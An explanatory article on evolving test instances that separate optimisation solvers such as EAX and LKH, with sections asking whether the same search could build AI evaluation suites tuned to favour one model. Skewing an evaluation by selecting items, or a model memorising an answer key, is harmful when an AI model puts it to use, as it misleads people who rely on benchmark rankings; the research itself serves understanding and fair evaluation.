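# Evolved test instances that separate two systems, and whether they can be tuned to favour one AI model

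## Background: test instances, performance gaps and what it means to favour one system

A benchmark is a set of test problems, also called a suite, used to compare computer programs. Each problem is called an instance. Since the early 2000s, researchers in optimisation (the study of finding the best solution among many) have written search programs that construct instances automatically. Some of these programs search for problems that are hard in general. Others search for problems that one method handles easily and its rival handles badly, and they succeed often enough that changing the suite can reverse the ranking of two methods. AI models are also ranked on suites of test problems, so the same kind of search might produce a suite on which a chosen model looks better than its competitors.

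### Solvers, and why none of them wins everywhere

The usual example in this field is the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a map once. Five cities allow 12 different tours, few enough to check by hand, but twenty cities allow about 60 million billion. A solver is a program that looks for the best solution to such a problem, or at least a good one. Exact solvers prove that no shorter tour exists, while heuristic solvers look for a good tour quickly, without a proof.

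For almost any intensively studied problem, different solvers do best on different instances. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) calls this performance complementarity. It rejects a popular explanation, the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem. The theorem strictly applies only to arbitrary problems, whereas the problems people care about have compact descriptions. Complementarity is therefore an observed fact about particular solvers, and we can't assume that a new pair of systems will show it without testing them.

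If two solvers are complementary, with A fast on clustered maps and B on evenly spread ones, a user should choose between them for each map. Algorithm selection automates this choice. A program measures features of an instance that are quick to compute, such as how clustered its cities are, and predicts which solver will do best on it. Kerschke and colleagues compare such a program with the single solver that is best over the whole suite and with a hypothetical selector that always picks the best solver for each instance. On combinatorial problems, good selectors close between 25% and 96% of the performance gap between the two.

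A selector learns from examples which solver to choose, and it can't learn this from maps on which the same solver always wins. This is the main reason researchers want instances that separate solvers, and it is an innocent one. A solver competition instead looks for the single best solver over a whole set of instances, so the make-up of the set can decide the winner.

### How a search program builds an instance

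Most of this work uses an evolutionary algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters candidates at random and keeps those that score better. A fitness function computes the score, which the search tries to raise or lower. In a simple example with four towns on a straight road, the search targets a solver that always drives to the closest unvisited town (the nearest-neighbour rule). Fitness is the number of kilometres by which the solver's tour exceeds the shortest one.

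1. Draw an instance at random. Home is at kilometre 0, with towns 1 km east, 3 km east and 2 km west.
2. Run the solver and compute the fitness. It drives 10 km, which is also the shortest tour, so the fitness is 0.
3. Copy the instance and change the copy at random. The town 3 km east moves to 5 km east.
4. Score the copy, and keep it if it is no worse than the original. From the first town the western one is now closer than the eastern one, so the solver turns back and drives 16 km where 14 would do. The fitness is 2, and the copy replaces the original.
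5. Return to step 3 until the time runs out. If the next change puts the western town 2 km east of home, the solver finds the shortest tour again, the fitness falls to 0 and the program discards the copy.

*Generating Instances with Performance Differences for More Than Just Two Algorithms* (Bossek and Wagner, 2021) uses a simple loop of this kind. Larger versions keep a population of instances and combine pairs of them. The program only needs to run the solver and read off a number, so it doesn't need any information about how the solver works inside.

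The choice of number therefore settles what the search will find. Suppose that it has three candidate maps, and that solvers A and B score as follows out of 100 (the figures are invented):

| Candidate | Score of A | Score of B | Shortfall of A | Gap, whoever leads | Gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 20 | 25 | **80** | 5 | −5 |
| Map 2 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 40 | **+40** |
| Map 3 | 35 | 90 | 65 | **55** | −55 |

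A search for maps that are hard for A keeps map 1, a search for maps that separate the solvers in either direction keeps map 3, and a search for maps where A wins keeps map 2. The last column is a signed gap, which is a performance gap with the intended winner chosen in advance. Reversing the subtraction makes the search favour B, and nothing else in the program has to change.

All of these aims occur in practice. *MOSAIC* (2026), a project that evolves solvers and instances against each other, grades sets of instances by how widely the results of a group of solvers spread, regardless of which solver does best. Marrero, Segredo and colleagues (2022) use a search that rewards instances that suit one target algorithm within a group. It also rewards novelty, so that the instances differ from one another.

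A signed search can also fail because no instance favours the chosen system. On the straight road, a solver that drives to the eastern end, then to the western end and then home always takes the shortest tour, so no arrangement of towns lets the nearest-neighbour rule beat it. Bossek and Wagner likewise warn that if one real solver outperforms the rest by orders of magnitude on almost every instance, no search can produce a ranking that puts it last.

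### From hard instances to pairs of solvers

The computer scientist Jano van Hemert was among the first to evolve test instances, and at first he aimed only to make them difficult. In *Evolving Binary Constraint Satisfaction Problem Instances that are Difficult to Solve*, van Hemert (2003) evolved puzzles in which a solver must give each variable a value without breaking any rule. He did this partly because he worried that researchers who compare methods on the same few problem sets may fit their tools to the quirks of those sets.

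Two years later came the travelling salesman. In 2005 van Hemert, in *Property analysis of symmetric travelling salesman problem instances acquired through evolution*, attacked two variants of the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, a method that improves a tour by exchanging its edges. The chained variant restarts again and again from a slightly disturbed version of its last tour. The other variant adds a correction meant to keep clusters of cities from slowing it down. Each run of the search started from 30 random maps of 100 cities and went on for 600 generations, with the number of edge exchanges as fitness. After 190 runs against each variant, van Hemert gave each solver the maps evolved against the other. These are the mean numbers of edge exchanges, where fewer is better:

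| Suite | Chained Lin–Kernighan | Lin–Kernighan with cluster compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Random maps | 130,539 | 19,660 |
| Maps evolved against the chained variant | 1,753,790 | 207,822 |
| Maps evolved against the cluster-compensated variant | 268,544 | 1,934,790 |

The cluster-compensated variant needs between six and seven times less effort than its rival on random maps, but about seven times more on maps evolved to be hard for it. The search that produced those maps never ran the rival, so the gap was a by-product. Some of the difficulty is common to both variants, since each also needs more effort on the maps evolved against the other than on random ones.

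In the same experiment, the choice of metric also determines the winner, without any search for instances. The cluster-compensated variant wins when solvers are scored by effort, but the chained variant wins on tour quality. On the random maps, the chained variant found the shortest tour 95.8% of the time, compared with about 6% for the cluster-compensated variant.

van Hemert (2006), in *Evolving combinatorial problem instances that are difficult to solve*, extended the method to three families of problems and obtained instances harder than those in popular benchmarks. By then others had put the comparison itself into the fitness function. Langdon and Poli (2007), in *Evolving Problems to Learn About Particle Swarm Optimizers and Other Search Algorithms*, took four optimisers that search a surface for its highest point, and evolved surfaces on which a named one would beat a named other.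 They tried every pair in both directions and succeeded each time. Later work aimed at much stronger travelling salesman solvers, among them the leading heuristics EAX and LKH.

An early surface that Langdon and Poli evolved seemed to favour one optimiser over another, but the difference disappeared when they reran both with new random numbers, and they had to evolve a second surface. The same problem still occurs. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) evolved a 20-city problem that took an exact solver a median of 9.97 seconds with the random seeds used in the search, but 1.31 seconds with fresh ones. Other gaps in their work persist with fresh seeds. One small scheduling problem, evolved against the solver CP-SAT, takes it 18.2 seconds (16.3 with fresh seeds), while the rival CP Optimizer needs 0.33. The hardest of 100,000 random problems of the same size took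 CP-SAT only 0.21 seconds.

### AI evaluations and tuned suites

An AI capability evaluation works similarly. Its makers collect items, each a question or task with a known answer or a way to check the result. They give every item to every model, mark the responses, and rank the models by accuracy, which is the share of items a model gets right.

When two models P and Q take the same suite, the items that both get right cancel out, and so do those that both get wrong. The difference in accuracy is

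(items only P gets right − items only Q gets right) ÷ all items.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, both models get 700 right, only P gets another 100 right, and only Q gets a different 100 right, so each model scores 80%. Removing 50 of the items that only Q gets right puts P ahead by 84.2% to 78.9%, though neither model has changed and every remaining item is sound. But if Q gets every item right that P does, no selection from these items can put P ahead, for the same reason that the nearest-neighbour rule could not win on the straight road.

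A tuned suite is a set of test instances that somebody has built or selected so that one named system does better against its rivals than it would on a fair sample of the stated domain. For AI, the named system is the target model and its rivals are the reference models. The definition includes a fair sample because a good model should lead on a good test, so a lead alone doesn't show that a suite is tuned. For example, if solver A wins on a set of clustered maps, it is legitimate to report that as a result about clustered maps, but the same maps are a tuned suite if they are labelled "travelling salesman problems".

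Unlike tuning the suite, training a model on the test changes the model and leaves the suite, which may be perfectly fair, as it was. Fravel and colleagues point out that in theory no single instance is hard, since some program simply stores its answer. A model that has memorised an answer key is much like that program. New items of the same kind will reveal the memorisation, but if a suite is tuned, new items from the same skewed procedure won't reveal it because they will share the skew.

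It can be harder to tell a tuned suite from one that reveals a real strength. Two of Langdon and Poli's surfaces produced gaps that looked equally convincing until somebody changed the conditions and measured again. On the first, an optimiser called differential evolution needed 770 evaluations on average, against 3,600 for a hill-climber. The hill-climber's code was written for a highest point with a value near 1, but the search that created the surface had put it at 0.017. With the surface rescaled to peak at 1, the hill-climber needs only 620 and would win, so the gap came from the scale of the surface's values. On the second, the optimiser CMA-ES found the top in 21 evaluations, helped by a setting that pushes its trial points onto the edge of the map, where the search had placed the answer. Without that help it needed 442, but its rival, a particle swarm, never found the top in 100 attempts,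 so the lead was real, at least for surfaces of that shape.

### Whether the method carries over to AI models

Past work in optimisation gives some reason to expect that a search over test items could give a chosen AI model a larger lead than it deserves, even if every item still has a correct answer and the suite still looks like a test of the stated skill. The search needs only the results of the systems it compares, and anyone who can query two AI models can get those.

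Two properties that help with the travelling salesman problem may be missing when the systems are AI models, though. First, any set of points is a valid instance with a shortest tour, so a random change can never spoil it, whereas randomly changing a few words of an exam question may well leave it with no right answer, or with a different one from the key. Second, Van Hemert's two solvers were complementary, with opposite weaknesses for the search to find. It is an open question how often one AI model gets right what a stronger rival gets wrong, and whether it would do so again on a second attempt.

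## Travelling salesman instances evolved to favour EAX or LKH

EAX and LKH are the two strongest heuristic solvers for the travelling salesman problem. Both usually find the shortest tour of a random 500-city map in about a second, so their performance on ordinary maps hardly differs. Since 2016, researchers have evolved thousands of maps that separate them, some favouring EAX and others favouring LKH.

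LKH (Lin–Kernighan–Helsgaun) is Keld Helsgaun's version of an edge-exchanging method. In 2005, van Hemert evolved instances that were hard for variants of the same method. LKH works on a single tour, exchanging a few edges at a time as long as this shortens the tour. When no exchange helps, it disturbs the tour and continues exchanging edges.

EAX (edge assembly crossover) is itself an evolutionary algorithm, with tours as its candidates. As Heins, Whitley and Kerschke explain in *To Repair or Not to Repair?* (2025), it lays one tour over another and traces a loop whose edges alternate between the two. It then replaces the first tour's edges on that loop with the second tour's. If the result is several separate round trips, a repair step joins them.

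Researchers mostly compare the restart versions of the two solvers, which begin afresh whenever the solver's own stopping rule ends an attempt.

### From two Lin–Kernighan variants to the leading solvers

In a series of papers that ran to 2011, Kate Smith-Miles and van Hemert compared the two Lin–Kernighan variants. They evolved maps that were easy or hard for one variant in particular, measured features of the maps, and trained a program that used those features to predict with high accuracy which variant would do better.

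Smith-Miles and Lopes (2012), in *Measuring instance difficulty for combinatorial optimization problems*, explain that researchers using this approach evolve the maps first and then look for what they have in common, rather than starting from known properties of hard maps. In van Hemert's sets, the maps hard for the chained variant had more clusters of cities than random maps, most noticeably between two and six. The maps hard for the cluster-compensated variant had no more clusters than random maps, but their cities were closer together.

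Bossek and Trautmann (2016), in *Evolving Instances for Maximizing Performance Differences of State-of-the-Art Inexact TSP Solvers*, moved on to the restart versions of EAX and LKH. They put the performance difference between the two solvers into the fitness function and evolved some instances to favour EAX and others to favour LKH. In a companion paper, *Understanding Characteristics of Evolved Instances for State-of-the-Art Inexact TSP Solvers* (2016), they looked for features that distinguish the two groups.

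These maps separated the solvers but looked much alike, which is a drawback for training an algorithm selector, because it needs examples with varied features to learn which features matter. Bossek, Kerschke and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Diverse TSP Instances by Means of Novel and Creative Mutation Operators*, therefore tried to vary the maps while keeping the performance gap between the solvers.

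### The 2019 search, step by step

The search favours one solver at a time. To favour EAX, it goes as follows:

1. Scatter 500 cities at random over a square. Do this five times, to get a population of five maps.
2. Pick one of the five maps at random and copy it. Pick a mutation operator (a rule for moving cities) at random and apply it to the copy.
3. Run Concorde, an exact solver, to find the length of the shortest tour on the new map.
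4. Run EAX and LKH five times each. A run succeeds when the solver finds a tour of that length, and fails if it hasn't done so after 300 seconds.
5. Compute the fitness, which is the PAR10 score of EAX divided by the PAR10 score of LKH. Lower is better.
6. Add the new map to the population and delete whichever of the six maps has the highest ratio.
7. Return to step 2 until 48 hours have passed, then output the map with the lowest ratio.

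To favour LKH, the researchers turn the fraction upside down.

PAR10 stands for penalised average runtime. It is the mean running time over all runs, with each failed run counted as ten times the cutoff:

PAR10 = (total time of successful runs + 10 × cutoff × number of failed runs) ÷ number of runs

In the final tests, Bossek and colleagues ran each solver ten times on each map with a one-hour cutoff. They counted a failed run as 36,000 seconds, ten times the cutoff, and scored each solver by its average time. On one evolved map, EAX scored 0.73 and LKH scored 32,487, which means that nine LKH runs failed and the tenth took about 871 seconds. On several other maps all ten LKH runs failed, which gives the maximum score of 36,000.

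Concorde has to run first to find the length of the shortest tour, because neither EAX nor LKH can prove that a tour is the shortest. Without that length, nobody could tell whether a run had found the shortest tour or a slightly longer one. Concorde's running time can grow exponentially with the number of cities, so Bossek and colleagues kept to 500.

Running the two heuristics also takes time. If all five LKH runs on a map reach the cutoff, they take 25 minutes in total, so a 48-hour search can test only about 115 such maps if the runs are done one after another. The search therefore slows down as it finds maps that are harder for LKH. The 2019 study produced 200 maps at 48 hours per search, or 400 days of running time.

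The study compared two groups of mutation operators. The simple group contains two operators from earlier research. One gives each city a 10% chance of moving to a random place on the map, and the other shifts cities by a small random distance. A random map still looks random after many such changes.

The new operators rearrange whole areas. "Explosion" pushes every city inside a circle of random centre and radius out beyond its edge, leaving a hole. "Linear projection" moves some of the cities onto a random straight line. "Grid" arranges the cities inside a random box in rows and columns. Bossek and colleagues took these ideas from real problems in chip design, where points often lie in lines and grids with empty space between them.

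### How large the gaps are

Bossek and colleagues evolved 50 maps for each direction and each group of operators. These are the mean PAR10 scores, in seconds, from the final tests with the one-hour cutoff:

| Maps of 500 cities | EAX | LKH | Failed LKH runs | Ratio of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0% | 1.7 in favour of LKH |
| Evolved for EAX, simple operators | 1.34 | 7,608 | 20% | 5,678 in favour of EAX |
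| Evolved for EAX, new operators | 0.97 | 8,231 | 22% | 8,485 in favour of EAX |
| Evolved for LKH, simple operators | 117.97 | 0.74 | 0% | 159 in favour of LKH |
| Evolved for LKH, new operators | 67.90 | 0.88 | 0% | 77 in favour of LKH |

The search succeeded in both directions. LKH is slightly faster on random maps, so the maps evolved to favour EAX reversed the ranking. Nearly all of the gap comes from slowing the other solver down, and the favoured solver hardly gets faster. EAX scores about one second both on random maps and on those evolved for it, and LKH stays between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds.

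The two directions are far from equal, however. EAX always found the shortest tour within the hour, even on maps evolved against it, so it never incurred the penalty for failed runs. LKH failed in about a fifth of its runs on the maps evolved against it, and penalties make up more than nine tenths of its score of 8,231. If a failed run counted as one hour instead of ten, the ratio would fall from 8,485 to between about 1,000 and 1,500. EAX would lead on these maps even without the penalty, because LKH's successful runs alone took 831 seconds on average, more than 800 times as long as EAX needed.

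A mean score also lets a few extreme maps strongly affect the result for a whole suite. On random maps, LKH leads by about half a second per map. On a single map with the average scores of the set evolved for EAX (new operators), LKH's score is about 8,230 seconds worse than EAX's. Adding that one map to a suite of up to about 15,800 random maps would put EAX ahead on mean PAR10. The extra map would hardly matter if the solvers were instead ranked by how often each was faster.

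*Deep Learning as a Competitive Feature-Free Approach for Automated Algorithm Selection* (2020) used the same method to build 1,000 maps of 1,000 cities each, half solved faster by EAX and half by LKH, and again found it much harder to evolve maps that favour LKH.

### Varied maps without a fitness function

Mutation gave the evolved maps a different layout from random ones, and selection kept them because of the performance gap between the two solvers. To isolate the effect of an unusual layout, Bossek and colleagues built 600 maps without selection. They started each from a random map, applied 1,000 mutations and kept every change, regardless of its effect on the solvers.

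These 600 maps had more varied features than three established collections of the same size (random maps, strongly clustered maps, and blends of the two). But they did not separate the solvers much. The ratio of the two scores mostly stayed close to 1 across sizes and collections. LKH did badly on a few maps, while EAX never came near the cutoff.

By contrast, Bossek and colleagues report that people can't distinguish the maps evolved with simple operators from random maps by eye, yet EAX leads LKH by more than 5,000 to 1 on them. An unusual layout is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a large gap. Selection on the ratio of the scores produced the gap.

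If somebody presented maps made with the simple operators as random 500-city problems, a sceptic could not detect the tuning by looking at them. The sceptic would have to draw new random maps and run both solvers again.

EAX and LKH can each do much worse than the other even on random maps that were not evolved. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) examines two maps from a generator that places 500 cities at random. On one, EAX found the shortest tour in 2 of 30 runs and LKH found it in all 30. On the other, EAX succeeded in all 30 runs and LKH in only 4. These maps were chosen for study, so they don't show how common such cases are.

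### Whether the gaps survive a change of rules

A gap that appears only under the exact conditions of the search would be of little use. In the 2019 study, each solver had five minutes during the search and an hour in the final test. Even with an hour, LKH could not solve many of the maps it had failed to solve in five minutes.

Bossek, Kerschke and Trautmann (2020), in *Anytime Behavior of Inexact TSP Solvers and Perspectives for Automated Algorithm Selection*, went further. They took the evolved maps, 100 for each direction, and tried shorter time limits. They also counted a run as successful if its tour was very slightly longer than the shortest one. The table gives the share of successful runs:

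| Maps evolved for | Tour accepted | Time limit | EAX | LKH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAX | Shortest only | 10 s | 100% | 24% |
| EAX | Shortest only | 100 s | 100% | 40% |
| EAX | Up to 0.01% longer | 10 s | 100% | 55% |
| EAX | Up to 0.01% longer | 100 s | 100% | 69% |
| LKH | Shortest only | 10 s | 26% | 100% |
| LKH | Shortest only | 100 s | 78% | 100% |
| LKH | Up to 0.01% longer | 10 s | 77% | 100% |
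| LKH | Up to 0.01% longer | 100 s | 95% | 100% |

The favoured solver leads in every row, although the search used only one time limit and accepted only the shortest tour. But LKH's lead becomes small under the most lenient rule. A tolerance of 0.01% on a 1,000-kilometre tour is 100 metres, which few drivers would notice. Someone planning routes who accepts that difference and can wait 100 seconds would have little reason to prefer LKH, even on maps evolved for it. EAX's lead holds up better, since LKH still fails in 31% of runs under the same rule.

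On larger random maps, by contrast, a tester can favour either solver by changing only the time limit. With 2,000 cities and 10 seconds, LKH found the shortest tour in 31% of runs and EAX in 4%. With 100 seconds, EAX found it in 91% of runs and LKH in 80%.

### Why LKH fails

Bossek and colleagues noticed in 2019 that the maps evolved for EAX with the new operators often have cities along a line and wide gaps that a tour has to cross. They also suggested that structured maps are easier for both solvers than random-looking ones. Their figures support this for EAX but not clearly for LKH, which failed slightly more often on the structured maps evolved against it than on the random-looking ones.

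In *Dancing to the State of the Art?*, Heins, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2024) studied 10,000 maps evolved by the 2019 method, each with 500 to 2,000 cities. They traced most of LKH's failures to one component, the candidate list.

LKH can't try every possible edge, so it considers only a short list of edges for each city. It ranks edges by how little length they would add if forced into a tree-like network, which is roughly the shortest set of edges that connects all the cities. Unlike a tour, which enters and leaves every city exactly once, this network can branch and have dead ends, so some edges in the shortest tour rank too low to make the list. Dense groups of cities make this worse, because short edges between neighbours fill the lists.

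An edge missing from the list can still get into the tour, for example by being in the starting tour or by closing a series of exchanges. One missing edge therefore does little harm, but several together can stop LKH from finding the shortest tour. Restarting doesn't help, because LKH computes the same list whatever the random seed. EAX starts each attempt with a fresh population of tours, which can bring in new edges.

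Heins and colleagues counted the missing edges on each map. Maps with none were mostly those evolved for LKH, and the more edges were missing, the more likely it was that the map came from a set evolved for EAX. This is only a correlation, so they also replaced the list. The new version of LKH takes its candidates from complete tours, which it builds quickly and improves piece by piece, and it draws up a new list at each restart. These are the mean PAR10 scores, in seconds, on the maps of 500 cities:

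| Maps evolved for | LKH, usual list | LKH, new lists | EAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAX, simple operators | 5,524 | 5.20 | 1.25 |
| EAX, new operators | 7,995 | 9.49 | 1.01 |
| LKH, simple operators | 0.89 | 0.45 | 110 |
| LKH, new operators | 1.32 | 0.47 | 62 |

With new lists, EAX's lead on the maps in the second row falls from nearly 8,000:1 to about 9:1. The times exclude preparing the lists, and the scores for EAX and the usual LKH come from older runs on different processors. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but these effects are far too small to explain this drop.

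Heins and colleagues write that the evolved maps were hard mainly for LKH's method of choosing candidates, and much less for its search procedure. They therefore consider earlier comparisons of the two solvers unfair. The measured gap was correct for LKH with its usual candidate list, and users who run it that way will still meet the weakness, but the gap was a poor measure of what the edge-exchanging method can do.

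The same table shows that a suite with equal numbers of maps favouring each solver isn't automatically neutral. The four groups of 500-city maps are equally large, and half the maps were designed to favour each solver. EAX's average score across all of them is about 44 seconds, while LKH with its usual list averages about 3,380, because LKH loses by far more on the maps that favour EAX than EAX does on the maps that favour LKH. With the new lists, LKH averages about 4 seconds on the same maps, which puts it ahead of EAX.

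The gaps are smaller on larger maps. With 2,000 cities, EAX leads the usual LKH by about 230 to 1 on maps evolved for EAX with new operators, while LKH leads by only about 6 to 1 on maps evolved for it with simple operators. One reason is that the favoured solver also takes longer on larger maps. EAX needs 19 seconds on its own maps instead of one, so the penalty limits the ratio to a lower value. The search may also have made less progress, since each fitness evaluation takes longer on a large map.

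### What the maps were for

EAX and LKH often had very similar results on benchmarks used before 2019. Bossek and colleagues concluded that those problems were too easy and too uniform to expose the solvers' strengths and weaknesses. They wanted maps that could train algorithm selectors and also help people understand the two solvers. Bossek and Wagner later extended the idea to more than two solvers.

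The maps have since helped researchers understand both solvers better. Heins and colleagues used them to repair LKH in 2024 and turned to EAX the following year. They ran EAX on the same 10,000 maps and recorded what happened each time it combined two tours in its first stage, where it applies one randomly chosen loop at a time. The most common kind of loop broke the tour into two pieces and was among the least likely to lead to a better tour. Loops that broke the tour into as many pieces as possible brought in few edges of the shortest tour, and rejoining the pieces tended to destroy such edges. The team therefore added a quick test of whether a loop will leave the tour whole. Their most promising variant is more efficient than standard EAX and finds better solutions on maps that were difficult for the standard version.

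## Forcing a chosen ranking on three solvers

A leaderboard usually has many entrants, so a suite that puts one ahead of a single rival may still leave it in third place. The searches that evolved maps to favour EAX or LKH compared only two solvers, which can finish in two orders. Three solvers can finish in six orders, and ten in more than three and a half million. Bossek and Wagner designed fitness functions for more than two solvers and tried them on three solvers for the Traveling Thief Problem.

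### The thief and the three solvers

In this problem a thief visits every city on a map once, returns home, and may steal items on the way. Each item has a profit and a weight, and the knapsack has a limited capacity. The thief pays rent for the whole trip and slows down as the knapsack fills, to a tenth of full speed when it is full. The score is the total profit minus the rent, so the best route depends on which items are stolen, and vice versa. Suppose the thief covers 1 km a minute with an empty knapsack, pays 2 a minute in rent, and finds an item worth 150 that would fill the knapsack. Stealing it with 10 km left to travel adds 90 minutes and 180 in rent, more than the item is worth. Stealing it with 5 km left adds only 90 in rent, so a longer tour that reaches that city later can beat a shorter one.

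All three solvers start by building a short tour with the chained Lin–Kernighan heuristic and filling the knapsack with a quick packing rule. S2 then changes only the choice of items, S4 changes only the tour, and C2 alternates between the two. Bossek and Wagner considered C2 generally superior, but thought the simpler solvers might beat it on instances where one half of the problem mattered much more than the other. They couldn't tell in advance what such instances would look like, so they relied on the search to find them.

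### Three fitness functions

The pairwise function takes two solvers, say S2 and C2, and rewards S2's lead over C2. It leaves out S4, which may rank anywhere.

The no-order function sorts the three scores and multiplies the two gaps between neighbours. Scores of 13, 10 and 8 give 3 × 2 = 6. This favours instances where the solvers' scores are evenly spaced, but the result is the same whichever solver comes first.

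The explicit-ranking function aims at one complete order. In Bossek and Wagner's example, solvers 1, 2 and 3 score 13, 10 and 8, and the desired order is 3, 1, 2. The function checks each pair of neighbours in that order. The last column shows what happens if another instance raises the score of solver 3 to 15:

| | Solver 3 scores 8 | Solver 3 scores 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of solver 3 over solver 1 | 8 − 13 = −5 | 15 − 13 = 2 |
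| Margin of solver 1 over solver 2 | 13 − 10 = 3 | 13 − 10 = 3 |
| Pairs in the right order | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the negative margins | −5 | 0 |
| Sum of the positive margins | 3 | 5 |
| **Fitness** | **(1, −5, 3)** | **(2, 0, 5)** |

The search compares two such triples by their first numbers. The second numbers matter only if the first are tied, and the third only if both earlier pairs are tied. The second instance wins here because 2 is more than 1. Once the search has reached the desired order, it rejects every change that breaks that order, and only the third number can still grow.

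At that stage the positive margins always add up to the first solver's lead over the last (15 − 10 = 5 in the example), so where the middle solver falls between them no longer matters. Scores of 15, 14.9 and 10 are as good as 15, 12.5 and 10, although a little noise could swap the top two in the first case.

### Which rankings the search reached

Each instance had 200 cities, with one, three, five or ten items per city. Bossek and Wagner evolved 240 instances with each fitness function, or 720 in all. With the pairwise and explicit-ranking functions, they ran 40 searches for each pair or order they targeted. To score a candidate, the search ran each relevant solver five times and took the median. The search stopped after about 47 hours, and each solver then ran 30 more times on the final instance. A search counted as successful if the medians of these new runs were in the intended order.

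These are the success rates of the pairwise searches that involved C2:

| Intended order | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| C2 above S2 | 97.5% |
| C2 above S4 | 85% |
| S4 above C2 | 20% |
| S2 above C2 | 10% |

The explicit-ranking searches had the same difficulty. Of the 240 instances under each fitness function, more than 110 had the order C2, S4, S2, and about 80 had C2, S2, S4. An even split would have given 40 for each of the six orders, but at most about 50 were left for the four orders in which C2 doesn't come first. Some searches for those orders did succeed, and in one published instance S2 comes first, S4 second and C2 last. S2 seems to do best when many items have similar weights and profits.

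Part of the trouble was noise, because on many instances a solver scored one of two values more or less at random. Bossek and Wagner give an example in which S2 scores 10, 10, 1, 1 and 10 in five runs, while S4 scores 10, 1, 1, 10 and 1. The medians are 10 and 1, so the search records a lead of 9 for S2. If both solvers score 10 half the time, S2 will show this lead by chance on one instance in four. The search keeps that instance, and the final 30 runs may well reverse the order. Most searches appeared to make steady progress towards an order that the final runs then contradicted.

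A follow-up with 30 runs per candidate gave similar results. More runs wouldn't necessarily change them, because the median of a solver that scores 10 or 1 with equal probability keeps jumping between the two however many runs there are. The mean would settle near 5.5 for both solvers and show that they tie. But noise can't explain the whole pattern, since it would hurt C2 as often as help it, and the searches for C2 nearly always succeeded.

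### When one solver dominates

The method also had trouble because C2 is better on most instances, so the three solvers have little of the complementarity it needs. This is a mild case of the problem Bossek and Wagner warn of, where one solver dominates so thoroughly that no search can make it come last. In the extreme case, combining instances into a suite doesn't help either, because a solver that beats a rival on every instance also has the better average on every suite.

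When a leaderboard ranks three or more solvers by average score, one can come top without winning on any single instance, which is impossible with only two. Suppose that solver A scores 10 and 0 on two instances, B scores 0 and 10, and the target scores 7 on both. The target comes second each time but has the highest average, at 7 against 5 and 5. Someone who wants to put the target first therefore needs a mixture of instances on which its rivals fail in turn.

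Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether one solver really dominates another. In *A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances*, Dang, Akgün and colleagues (2022) examined five problems from the MiniZinc Challenge, a yearly contest for solvers that handle many kinds of constraints. The contest used five to ten instances of each problem. Yuck, a solver based on local search, scored zero in direct comparison with Google's OR-Tools on all of them.

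Dang and colleagues then ran a search with Yuck as the favoured solver. The search adjusted the settings of an instance generator instead of altering instances directly, with a budget of 2,000 evaluations per problem. It found 431 instances favouring Yuck on a problem about robots building with blocks, 110 on a scheduling problem, 3 on production planning, and none on carpet cutting or a routing problem. So the complete dominance over Yuck that appeared in the contest data didn't hold on at least two of the problems.

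The scheduling problem is the more striking of the two. Dang and colleagues also made a neutral suite for it, with instances of moderate difficulty for each of four solvers, and Yuck came last on it by a wide margin. Yet the targeted search found 110 scheduling instances on which Yuck beats OR-Tools, mostly by a lot. That is at least eleven times as many as the contest used, so they could easily fill a suite. Yuck wouldn't necessarily come first on that suite, because the search compared it only with OR-Tools.

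The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the search discarded every instance that OR-Tools solved in under ten seconds, and the generators for these two problems produced hardly any others. For carpet cutting, many of the generator's settings produced no instances, and most of the instances from the other settings were trivial. A better generator might have found something. *MOSAIC* nevertheless uses a failed search as its working test of dominance. If at most ten rounds of evolution find no instance that favours one heuristic of a pair, the method assigns that heuristic's whole region of the instance map to the other.

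### Novelty search

*A novelty-search approach to filling an instance-space with diverse and discriminatory instances* (Marrero, Segredo and colleagues) uses a simpler gap because it only needs the target solver to come first, whatever the order of the others. The gap is the target's average score minus that of its best rival, so it is positive only if the target has a higher average than every rival. The search also rewards instances that differ from those it has already found.

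They tested it on the knapsack problem, which is the thief's problem without the map. A solver chooses items for the greatest total profit without exceeding the capacity. Eight features describe an instance, among them the capacity and the largest and smallest weights. An instance's novelty is the average distance between its features and those of its three nearest neighbours, which may be current candidates or earlier ones kept in an archive. The fitness is a weighted sum:

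fitness = φ × gap + (1 − φ) × novelty

When φ = 1, only the gap counts. Suppose one instance has a gap of 20 and a novelty of 5, and another has a gap of 12 and a novelty of 40. The first scores higher when φ = 1 (20 against 12), but the second scores higher when φ = 0.6 (23.2 against 14).

After each round, the search adds an instance to the output if its features differ by more than a fixed distance from those of every instance already there. One run therefore returns a set of instances for one target, whereas a run of the 2019 travelling salesman search returned a single map.

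The first four solvers were the same evolutionary algorithm and differed only in how often they combined two candidates (70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time). The search still found between 80 and 110 instances for each solver, and no solver did significantly worse than any rival on the instances found for it. But many comparisons were draws, especially those against the 100% version.

In *Synthesising Diverse and Discriminatory Sets of Instances using Novelty Search* (2024), the same team also ran the search without the reward for novelty. The novel sets covered the map of features more evenly, with a score of 0.79 against 0.60, where 1 is a perfectly even spread. But the variety had a price. These are the instances on which each target clearly beat the 100% version:

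| Target | With novelty | Without novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% version | 25 of 90 (28%) | 41 of 70 (59%) |
| 80% version | 21 of 101 (21%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| 90% version | 18 of 110 (16%) | 59 of 70 (84%) |

A solver's leaderboard position depends on beating its strongest rival, so when solvers are this similar, a varied test suite is less effective than a repetitive one at forcing a chosen ranking.

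The conflict largely disappeared when the solvers differed in design and used no randomness. Marrero and colleagues tested four simple packing rules, such as "lightest item first" and "most profitable item first". The search found 1,606 instances, and the target rule beat all three rivals on every one. The count per target ranged from 774 for the most-profitable rule to 22 for the rule that takes the item with the best profit per unit of weight first.

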